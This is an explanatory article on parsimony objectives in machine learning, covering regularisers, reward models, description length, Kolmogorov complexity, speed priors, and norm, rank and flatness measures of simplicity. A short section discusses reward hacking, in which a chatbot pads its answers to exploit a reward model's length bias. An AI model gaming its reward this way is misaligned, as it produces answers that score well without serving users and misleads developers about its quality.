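# Parsimony objectives for learned representations and reward models: how simplicity is defined, measured and trained for

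## What is a parsimony objective, and what is it meant to achieve?

In machine learning, a parsimony objective is a term in the training objective, or a rule for choosing among trained models, that favors simpler candidates among those that fit the same data. It applies Occam's razor, the maxim that one should take the simpler explanation when other things are equal. Statisticians have long used such rules to choose between a straight line and a wavier curve through the same points. Researchers now apply them to neural networks, to the representations that networks learn of their inputs, and to the reward models that score a chatbot's answers.

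Data alone never determine which model to choose. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that infinitely many functions can match a training set and diverge everywhere else. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its architecture, the training procedure and any added penalties.

### Losses, regularisers and representations

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. A regulariser is a further term that penalises some property of the model, so that training minimises

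training loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much fit the designer will give up for a smaller penalty.

Suppose a model predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, a and b, that are always equal in the training data. If weights that sum to 3 fit the data, then (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (103, −100) all have the same training loss. The L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, distinguishes them, with values of 9, 4.5 and 20,609. The choice of weights matters when a and b differ. For a = 2 and b = 1, the three models predict 6, 4.5 and 106. The penalty rules out the model with the absurd prediction of 106, but it doesn't establish that 4.5 is a better prediction than 6, which depends on where the data came from.

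A parsimony objective can break ties between models that fit the data perfectly. On noisy data, it can also give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the first an "inductive bias" and reserve "regularisation" for the second.

A network's representation of an input is the set of activations, or numbers, that its inner units produce for that input. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the training of representations in the same two-part form. A task loss determines what information the representation must preserve, and a weighted constraint determines what structure it should have. The constraint may penalize the sum of the activations' absolute values, which pushes most activations to zero, or the amount of information the representation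 carries about the input.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they have people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score the chosen answers higher, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the final internal activations into a single number.

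The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The loss for that comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

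Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. A reward model could therefore add 50 points to every answer to any question that contains the word "please" without changing its fit to comparisons between answers to the same question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) goes further and argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which makes the Bradley–Terry formula one option among several. On either view, many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and a preference for simplicity is one way to choose among them.

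Choosing between reward functions is harder when they rank answers differently. Suppose people have compared many pairs of answers to school mathematics questions, and two rules could explain their choices. One rule ranks the longer answer higher and matches 90% of the comparisons. The other checks whether the answer is correct, which needs a longer description but matches 99%. A parsimony objective has to weigh the correctness rule's better fit against its extra length.

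The percentages are invented, but the length rule has real counterparts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports from earlier studies that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators choose. Reward models can therefore learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics, where one can shorten or pad an answer without changing whether it is right. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, favoured wordy answers, while some state-of-the-art models penalised length too heavily.

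### What is supposed to be simple

"Simple" can describe at least four things in such a system. One is the function the network computes, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, however it arrives at them.

The simplicity of a network's weights is separate from the simplicity of the function it computes, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by 10, followed by one that multiplies by 0.1, does the same as two units that multiply by 1, but the sums of squared weights are 100.01 and 2. Activations can also be simple when the weights are not, because a network with a great many weights may need only a few active units to encode any one input, just as a large vocabulary allows short messages.

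Simplicity can also be measured for the reward function itself, the mathematical function that assigns a score to each pair of question and answer. A programmer can write the length rule in one line of code, although a reward model that has learned it may have billions of weights. Because many reward functions express the same preferences, one can measure the simplicity of the simplest one instead of the one the network learned. The bonus for "please" would then not add to the measured complexity.

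### What simplicity is expected to bring

Designers rarely want simplicity for its own sake. The oldest reason for wanting it is generalisation, which means low error on new cases from the same source as the training data. A designer can see a model's error on the training set but not its error on new cases, and needs to know how far apart the two can be. Suppose a learner picks one rule from a fixed list of N rules after seeing m independent examples. A standard result guarantees, with 95% probability, that for every rule on the list the two error rates differ by at most

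√( ln(40N) / 2m )

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 rules, the bound is 0.023. If the list instead contains every possible setting of a million bits of weights, the bound is 5.9, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A longer list is more likely to contain a rule that fits the examples by luck.

Statistical learning theory extends the argument to infinite classes of models by replacing the length of the list with capacity, a measure of a class's flexibility. It also yields a selection rule called structural risk minimisation, which sorts the classes by capacity and chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that this justifies giving up some fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, because the theory's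 guarantee requires that trade.

But the guarantee applies to a class of models, while most parsimony objectives for neural networks penalise properties of a single model. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a short list of very complicated rules has the same guarantee as a short list of simple ones. The family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number.

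Large networks fall outside the guarantee. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, standard image networks fitted randomly generated labels almost perfectly, so their capacity is far too high for the classical bounds. The same networks did well on new images after training on the true labels, and nearly as well with the regularisers switched off. Theorists commonly respond that training favours simple models among those that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation in the way that the classical theorems do for classes, though they do not claim to have checked every result. Some bounds for compressed networks do give informative numbers, but they are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible under a code fixed in advance, which is an assumption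 about the data. If Sterkenburg and colleagues are right, using a simplicity penalty on a large network also relies on an assumption about the problem at hand, which may be a good one, but appealing to Occam's razor does not make it more likely to hold.

Another purpose of parsimony is readability. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, says that parsimony is one of the most common stand-ins for interpretability because people can hold only so much in mind at once. It adds that only tests with people can measure interpretability itself. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also argue that comprehension and compression are closely linked, since a good explanation uses regularities in the observations to describe them more briefly. They warn that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. One can count the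 entities an explanation posits, which treats intricate and trivial entities alike, or measure the number of bits needed to state it or the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Inferring that a short description is readable requires an assumption about people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by giving shorter codes to whatever people find easier to understand, so that compression follows readability by construction. It also conjectures that most of what a capable network does is understandable. If the conjecture is false for some network, the method should find no simpler description of that network.

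A more recent hope is that parsimony will make rewards hard to game. Systems can earn high scores from a reward model without the behaviour the scores were meant to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking, and UK AISI lists it as an open problem. One argument for simplicity comes from the theory of overfitting. A very flexible reward model can memorise accidental patterns in its training comparisons, and each pattern may give some strange answers higher scores than they deserve. Because the chatbot is trained to earn high scores, it will tend to find those answers. A simpler reward function has less room to memorise such patterns.

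That argument covers only complicated errors. The length rule is very simple, and a chatbot can exploit it by padding its answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models and found that surface features of this kind were unevenly spread between the answers people chose and those they rejected, which can lead reward models to rely on them. A simplicity penalty leaves such regularities in place, and a heavier penalty could entrench them. UK AISI knows of no prior work on how to keep the benefits of a simplicity bias without harmful generalisation.

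### From intention to training

No training procedure can minimise "unreadable" or "easy to game" directly. A designer starts from an intended notion, chooses a formal measure to express it, and then usually needs a surrogate, a quantity that training can minimise in place of the measure. Typical choices look like this:

| Intended notion | Formal measure | Surrogate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Bits needed to state the network | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
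| Readability | Number of active features per input (L0) | Sum of absolute activations (L1) |
| Resistance to gaming | Bits needed to state the reward function | Penalty on the reward model's weights or activations |

Surrogates are necessary because gradient descent, the standard training method, uses the slope of the objective. A count of active features stays constant under most small changes and then jumps, so it has no useful slope.

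The chain can break at three places. First, the measure may fail to capture the intention. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues that an equation extracted from data by an algorithm is not interpretable, even if it has few terms, unless scientists can connect it to principles they already know. On this view, sparsity only leaves open the possibility of a later interpretation.

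The surrogate may also fail to track the measure. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) store each weight as a fraction and count the bits. The weight 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes more bits than 0.1 (1/10), yet L1 and L2 penalties penalize it less because it is smaller. In principle, the digits of a single small weight could encode an entire text. They tested the penalties on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, starting an evolutionary search from a 139-bit network that predicts such strings as well as possible. Under an L2 penalty, the search moved to a 600-bit network with a test loss 11.4% above the optimum. Under an L1 penalty, it moved to a 460-bit network with a loss 0.2% above. A penalty on the bits themselves kept the network at 139 bits and within 0.1% of the optimum, but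 gradient descent cannot use that penalty because it has no gradient.

Even a surrogate that tracks the measure is of little use if the optimiser never reaches its minimum. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a differentiable penalty that approximates description length. On an algorithmic task, it correctly favoured a compact, hand-constructed solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such a solution.

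Comparing the trained network with a known good solution, like the ones in these two studies, shows which part of the method failed. If the known solution has a lower penalised loss, the optimiser is at fault. If the trained network has the lower penalised loss, but a higher loss once the formal measure replaces the surrogate, the surrogate is at fault. If the trained network has the lower loss under the formal measure too and still does the wrong thing, the measure does not express what the designer wanted.

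Suppose training on the mathematics comparisons ends with the length rule. There may have been too few comparisons for the correctness rule's better fit to outweigh its added complexity. A better optimiser would then only return the length rule more reliably, and the designer needs more data or another measure of simplicity. Or the correctness rule may score better on the formal measure but need large weights, which L2 regularisation penalises heavily, and then a different penalty could help. It is also possible that the correctness rule has the lowest penalised loss but training picked up the length rule early and never left it, in which case no change to the definition of simplicity would fix the problem.

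## What does description length measure, and what does it leave to choice?

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed code. For the two rules that might explain people's choices between mathematics answers, description length measures a rule's complexity and its errors in the same unit, so we can add them. But someone has to choose the code first, and that choice can determine which rule has the shorter description.

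### The shortest program

The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other. The complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no such shortcut. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than n, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

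K depends on the machine U, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C

The bound holds because an interpreter for V's language, followed by the shortest V-program for x, is a program for U that outputs x. K_U(x) therefore exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with U and V swapped. C is the length of the longer of the two interpreters and does not depend on x.

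The constant C hardly matters for long strings. If C is 10,000 bits, the complexity of a billion-bit string differs between two machines by at most 0.001% of the string's length. But if one rule takes 10 bits and another takes 200, the same C allows their order to reverse on another machine, because switching machines can change each rule's length by up to C and the gap between them by up to 2C.

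Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the meaning of "up to a constant" depends on what one fixes first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, the difference between machines can be arbitrarily large. For example, given a random file of a million bits, one can build a machine that prints the file whenever a program starts with 0, and runs the rest as an ordinary program when it starts with 1. On this machine the file has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of every other string increases by at most one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for this machine has to contain the file.

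No algorithm computes K for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can tell which. Impossibility can also be proved by contradiction. Suppose a 10,000-bit program computed K. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a program of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity. One can still approach K from above by giving all programs more and more time and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K, but in general nobody can tell when it has.

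### The two-part code

The minimum description length (MDL) principle replaces the search over all programs with a code that people can use. It selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. In the usual illustration, a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, both have the pairs of answers. Only Alice knows which answer people picked in each pair, and she wants to tell Bob in as few bits as possible.

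If Alice and Bob share a model that gives a choice the probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that choice. A choice with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.32 bits. The sum over all choices is the usual training loss, measured in bits. If Bob doesn't have the model, Alice can send it first. The total is the two-part code length,

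L(y | x) = min over θ of [ L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L(θ) for the bits needed to state them, and yᵢ for the choice on pair xᵢ. L(θ) takes the place of the penalty in a regularised loss, and its weight λ is 1 because both terms are in bits.

Suppose the length rule, which errs on 10% of comparisons, takes 10 bits to state, and the correctness rule, which errs on 1%, takes 200. Each rule gives its favoured answer a probability equal to its accuracy. Under the length rule, a comparison costs on average 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits. Under the correctness rule, it costs 0.081 bits. The totals for n comparisons are 10 + 0.469n and 200 + 0.081n:

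| Comparisons | No rule | Length rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 57 bits | 208 bits |
| 490 | 490 bits | 240 bits | 240 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 479 bits | 281 bits |

With 100 comparisons, stating the correctness rule takes a longer message than sending the raw choices. The break-even point is 190/0.388, or about 490 comparisons. Beyond that, the rule saves more than its own extra length.

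The flip point depends on the language. In a language with a built-in arithmetic checker, the correctness rule might take only 20 bits, and the flip would come at about 26 comparisons. If arithmetic had to be defined from scratch, the rule might take 2,000 bits, and the flip would come at about 5,100. Enough data can outweigh any fixed difference in rule length here because the rules have different error rates. If both rules explained the choices equally well, more comparisons of the same kind would never separate them, and the preferred rule would depend only on the language.

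Choosing a code for the parameters means choosing a prior, the probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Shaw and colleagues write that a hypothesis with prior probability α takes −log₂ α bits to encode. A 10-bit rule therefore has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and a 200-bit rule has a prior probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Minimising the two-part code length selects the hypothesis that is most probable given that prior and the data.

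### Codes for neural networks

The two-part code is awkward for neural networks because the weights can take far more bits to state than the labels they predict. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to state. The labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, take only 166,000 bits to send without any model. Rounding the weights shortens the description but can worsen the fit, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision affects this trade-off.

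The prequential code avoids sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first label using the untrained network, both of them train on it, she sends the next label using the updated network, and so on. The code length is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_θ̂(i−1)(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ̂(i−1) are the weights after training on the first i−1 examples. In practice, researchers retrain only after each block of examples.

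For example, suppose a predictor counts how often people choose the longer answer, starting from a count of one for each outcome. If people choose the longer answer ten times in a row, the predictor gives those choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11, so the ten choices take 3.46 bits to encode. After training on all ten, the predictor gives the longer answer a probability of 11/12, and encoding the same choices at that probability would take 1.26 bits. The difference of 2.2 bits, called the regret, is an estimate of the model's own description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss.

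This reading needs a proof because the prequential code encodes only labels, not weights. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The bound applies to a particular code, which gives short descriptions to the weights that training is likely to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

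The variational code sends weights, but only as precisely as the data require. Alice fits a probability distribution β over the weights, draws one setting from it and sends that. The cost is lower than it looks because of the "bits back" argument. Suppose a single weight has 1,024 equally likely values, so naming one costs 10 bits, and 64 of those values fit the labels equally well. Alice can let 6 bits of some unrelated message decide which of the 64 she sends. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat Alice's fitting, find the same 64 values and recover the 6 bits from her pick. The weight has cost a net 4 bits. In general,

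L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_θ∼β [ −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where α is the prior and E is the average over weights drawn from β. KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same draws. In the example, it is log₂(1,024/64) = 4. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) treats the variational code as a kind of two-part code, since Alice still transmits the model explicitly. If α and β are Gaussian, gradient descent can minimise the whole expression. With the precision held fixed, the penalty on the average weights is then an L2 penalty.

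Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared how many bits different codes need for the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The figures below are in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
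| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The rows describe different networks. The two-part figures come from other researchers' networks and count only the weights, while for the variational and prequential codes Blier and Ollivier chose the network that each code compressed best. The networks chosen for the variational code were small, and the CIFAR-10 one classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for the network with the best prequential code. The paper also gives a second figure of 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST. None of this fully accounts for the range from 45,300 bits to over 428 million. Each figure is only an upper bound on the shortest description, so a long code doesn't prove that a network is complicated.

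Classical theory predicts much closer agreement. For well-behaved models with d parameters, the two-part and prequential codes both need about (d/2) log₂ n bits beyond the unavoidable noise in n labels. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, that is 7.8 million bits, far more than the raw labels take up. Deep networks do not meet the theory's assumptions, however. Blier and Ollivier concluded that the number of parameters is no obstacle to compression, but they could not explain why the variational code did so much worse. The optimiser may have missed the best distribution, or independent Gaussians may be too crude a family.

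The prequential figures include the extra bits needed when early predictions are poor, so they depend on more than the final network. They exclude the bits needed to describe the training procedure, which Alice and Bob share beforehand. One large network needed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images before its total code length fell below that of encoding the labels without a model, although its code length per label had dropped below the no-model level after 1,000.

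Training for short descriptions therefore involves a trade-off between the variational and prequential codes. The variational code supplies a gradient but gave loose bounds in these experiments. The prequential code gave much tighter bounds, but *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that it does not naturally provide a differentiable signal that takes little compute for each training batch.

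### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A program that solves a puzzle by trying every possible answer may be very short and take centuries to finish. Levin's complexity adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min over p of [ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) ]

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs one bit. Unlike K, this quantity is computable. Once some program has achieved a total of k bits, any program that is still running after 2^k steps is too expensive, and the search can drop it.

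Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses a similar idea to assign probabilities to strings. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that each program p that prints x adds about 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x) to the probability of x. Expressed in bits, the program's penalty is 2|p| + log₂ t(p, x), so length counts double. The paper also defines a variant in which a program's penalty is the same as in Levin's measure.

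Suppose two programs print the same solution. One searches blindly, is 60 bits long and takes 2⁵⁰ steps. The other uses a cleverer method, is 90 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps. The clever program scores lower on Levin's measure (100 bits against 110), but the search program scores lower under Schmidhuber's prior (170 against 190). If the clever program were only 75 bits long, it would score lower on both, at 85 and 160. People who agree that time should count therefore still have to choose how many extra bits to accept for a given reduction in running time.

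Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make only a logarithmic number of errors when predicting a deterministic sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. But neither prior is practical, because computing Schmidhuber's can take exponential time and the time bound for the variant is doubly exponential.

Finzi and colleagues limit running time instead of penalizing it, and look for the shortest total description among programs that finish within the limit. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long string. The generator and seed together form a short program for that string. But an observer with limited time and no seed sees only noise and cannot compress it. Whether the string counts as simple therefore depends on what the observer can compute, as well as on the language.

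### Does the language carry the content?

The main objection to description length as a measure of simplicity is that it depends on the choice of language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow ten zeros. In an ordinary language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". In a language that has the second pattern as a basic operation, the second program is shorter. Neth is criticising Solomonoff induction, which predicts by giving every program that reproduces the data a weight of 2^(−length). Unless there is a reason to prefer the first language, the method gives no reason to expect another zero.

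Sterkenburg generalises the objection. Every probability distribution over hypotheses corresponds to some code, and every code to some distribution, so every predictor favours whatever is short in some code. Advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the code.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) defends the theory by arguing that we should draw from it only conclusions that hold for every universal machine, as mathematicians in the field already do. This position is consistent, but it rules out most comparisons between short rules, because their results depend on which machine is used.

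Others appeal to large amounts of data. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and one can lengthen a short sequence by putting prior knowledge in front of it. The running example partly supports this. With 1,000 comparisons, the correctness rule has the shorter total in every language where stating it takes less than 388 bits more than stating the length rule. A designer can check whether the languages being considered meet that condition. Putting a mathematics textbook in front of the data would also shorten the statement of the correctness rule, but the designer decides whether to include the textbook.

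One could also look for a language that is natural in some objective sense. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tries to weight each computer by how easily other computers emulate it, so that contrived machines would count for little. The method follows a random process in which computers keep emulating one another and measures how often each appears in the long run. According to the paper's abstract in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no stable long-run distribution exists over the set of all computers. The abstract suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must also fail, although restricting the set of computers can remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer.

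Neth's dilemma challenges the argument that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. Solomonoff predictors for different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, but none of them is computable. Computable approximations exist, but two of them may never converge, so a defender of the argument cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a method that someone could run.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built by always adding the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, so that the predictor never does better than guessing. A program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra lines, so a simple predictor must fail on some fairly simple sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether an elegant computable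 method could at least predict large sets of simple sequences. Putnam's construction limits how elegant it could be, because a predictor that learns every sequence up to some complexity must have about that complexity itself.

Researchers looking for a usable prior have therefore turned to restricted languages. Shaw and colleagues show that codes with guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity exist for transformers, the networks behind current language models, but these guarantees also hold only up to a constant. UK AISI asks for a computable, Occam-style prior that an agent could plan with. It wants the time needed to find the best plan and to calculate how much the agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis at the start to grow only polynomially with description length. It names two candidate languages, string-machines and compositional polytope-MDPs, but lists the question as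 open. By Putnam's argument, any such prior must leave out some computable patterns, and the choice of language determines which.

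## When do norms, rank, flatness and description length disagree?

Description-length codes for neural networks take a lot of computation, so most designers instead use quantities that are easier to compute from a single set of trained weights, such as the norm of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, or flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. All have some link to description length, but they can rank two solutions in opposite orders, and some give different values to two networks that compute the same function.

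### Norms and rank

The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty sums their squares. Suppose again that a model predicts w₁a + w₂b, but b is now always 0.9 times a, so any weights with w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 3 fit the data. The weights (3, 0) have an L1 penalty of 3 and an L2 penalty of 9, while (1.66, 1.49) have an L1 penalty of 3.15 and an L2 penalty of 4.98. L1 therefore favours the model that ignores b, and L2 favours the model that spreads weight over both inputs.

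Choosing between L1 and L2 penalties is also a choice of code. L2 corresponds to a Gaussian distribution over weights, as in the variational code, and L1 to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero.

Rank is a property of a whole weight matrix, such as one layer of a network. It is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, it is the product of a 1,000 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 1,000 matrix, so 10,000 numbers specify it. Low rank counts as simple because the layer uses only a few combinations of its inputs, however large their weights.

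A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values. Rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Because rank is a count, it has no useful gradient, so designers often penalise the sum of the singular values instead, called the nuclear norm. The L2 penalty on a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values.

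### One function, two sets of weights

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As with the earlier pair of units that multiply by 10 and by 0.1, many weight settings give the same outputs, because a larger incoming weight can offset a smaller outgoing one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the idea that flatness explains generalisation.

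A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. The argument for flatness comes from description length. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that the weights at a flat minimum can be stated with low precision without losing performance, so their description is short.

Take a single unit that should output 6 for an input of 1, with half the squared error as its loss. The curvature in the table is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, one of the usual measures of sharpness:

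| | 2 in, 3 out | 20 in, 0.3 out |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an input of 1 | 6 | 6 |
| L1 penalty | 5 | 20.3 |
| L2 penalty | 13 | 400.09 |
| Curvature of the loss | 13 | 400.09 |

The curvature equals the L2 penalty only because the example is so small. Raising the outgoing weight by 0.1 changes the output to 6.2 in one case and to 8 in the other, so the loss rises a hundred times as much. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, there are other weights that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large curvature.

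Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, the good weights form an endless strip along the curve where the two weights multiply to 6. The strip gets thinner further out, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues show that the low-loss region also has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network with non-zero weights in both layers, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

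Whether the description length also changes depends on how the code sets the precision of the weights. Suppose the output may be off by at most 0.06. With weights 2 and 3, the incoming weight may be off by 0.02 or the outgoing one by 0.03. With 20 and 0.3, the tolerances are 0.2 and 0.003. A code with one precision for all weights must use the smallest tolerance, so it needs about 2.7 more bits per weight in the second case. A code that sets the precision of each weight separately needs the same total for both pairs, because 0.02 × 0.03 equals 0.2 × 0.003. According to the sharpness-aware study, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who proposed flat minima as a form of simplicity in 1997, already recognized that flatness alone does not ensure a short description. They asked for minima that are equally flat in every weight.

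An L2 penalty works better during training than as a measure afterwards. Among all pairs of weights with a product of 6, the sum of squares is lowest when both are √6, where it equals 12. If training reaches that minimum, the penalty is twice the product, so it depends only on the function. But if training stops early or uses a weak penalty, the L2 value also depends on how the optimiser divided the product between the two weights.

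Gradient descent can also settle at some equivalent weights but not others, depending on the step size. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step size above 2/h makes each update overshoot by more than the last. With a step size of 0.01, training can settle at (2, 3), where the limit is 0.15, but not at (20, 0.3), where it is 0.005. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes results that build on this limit and try to bound the error at all minima flat enough for a given step size. In the single-unit example, however, moving to a flatter minimum changes the weights but not the predictions.

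Among minima that compute different functions, flatter ones sometimes generalise better and sometimes do not. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, identified three cases in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flat minima also fail to generalise. In a third group, such bad models exist but the algorithms still generalise well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

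In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams (2025) reports large experiments in which penalising norms conflicted with finding flat minima. Networks trained with weight decay, the usual way to apply an L2 penalty, often ended at sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation. The same happened with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima. This may be partly because a tighter boundary between classes can require a sharper minimum, even when the boundary is correct.

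### A matrix with a missing entry

Rescaling shows that a measure can depend on something irrelevant. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives an example in which two measures disagree about which function is simpler. A 2 × 2 matrix has the rows (w, 1) and (1, 0). The learner has to predict w from the other three entries, and every value of w fits this training data perfectly.

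The product of the singular values equals the absolute value of the determinant, w × 0 − 1 × 1, so it is 1 for every w. If one singular value grows, the other shrinks. Their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(w² + 4).

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 2 | 1.001 |

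Exact rank cannot separate these solutions. Effective rank is a smooth version of it that treats a singular value close to zero as almost absent. One divides each singular value by their sum to get shares ρ₁ and ρ₂, and computes

effective rank = exp( −ρ₁ ln ρ₁ − ρ₂ ln ρ₂ )

Effective rank is 2 when the two singular values are equal and close to 1 when one dominates. The nuclear norm is lowest at w = 0, where effective rank is highest. Effective rank has no minimum because it keeps falling towards 1 as w grows.

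Rank and nuclear norm favor different values of w if the known 0 is changed to 0.1. At w = 10, the rows are (10, 1) and (1, 0.1). One is ten times the other, so the rank is 1, but the nuclear norm is 10.1. The lowest nuclear norm is 2, at w = 0.1, where the rank is 2. The low-rank answer of 10 is right if each true entry is the product of a row factor and a column factor, but 0.1 is the better guess if large entries are rare in tables of this kind. The three known entries are not enough to determine which assumption holds.

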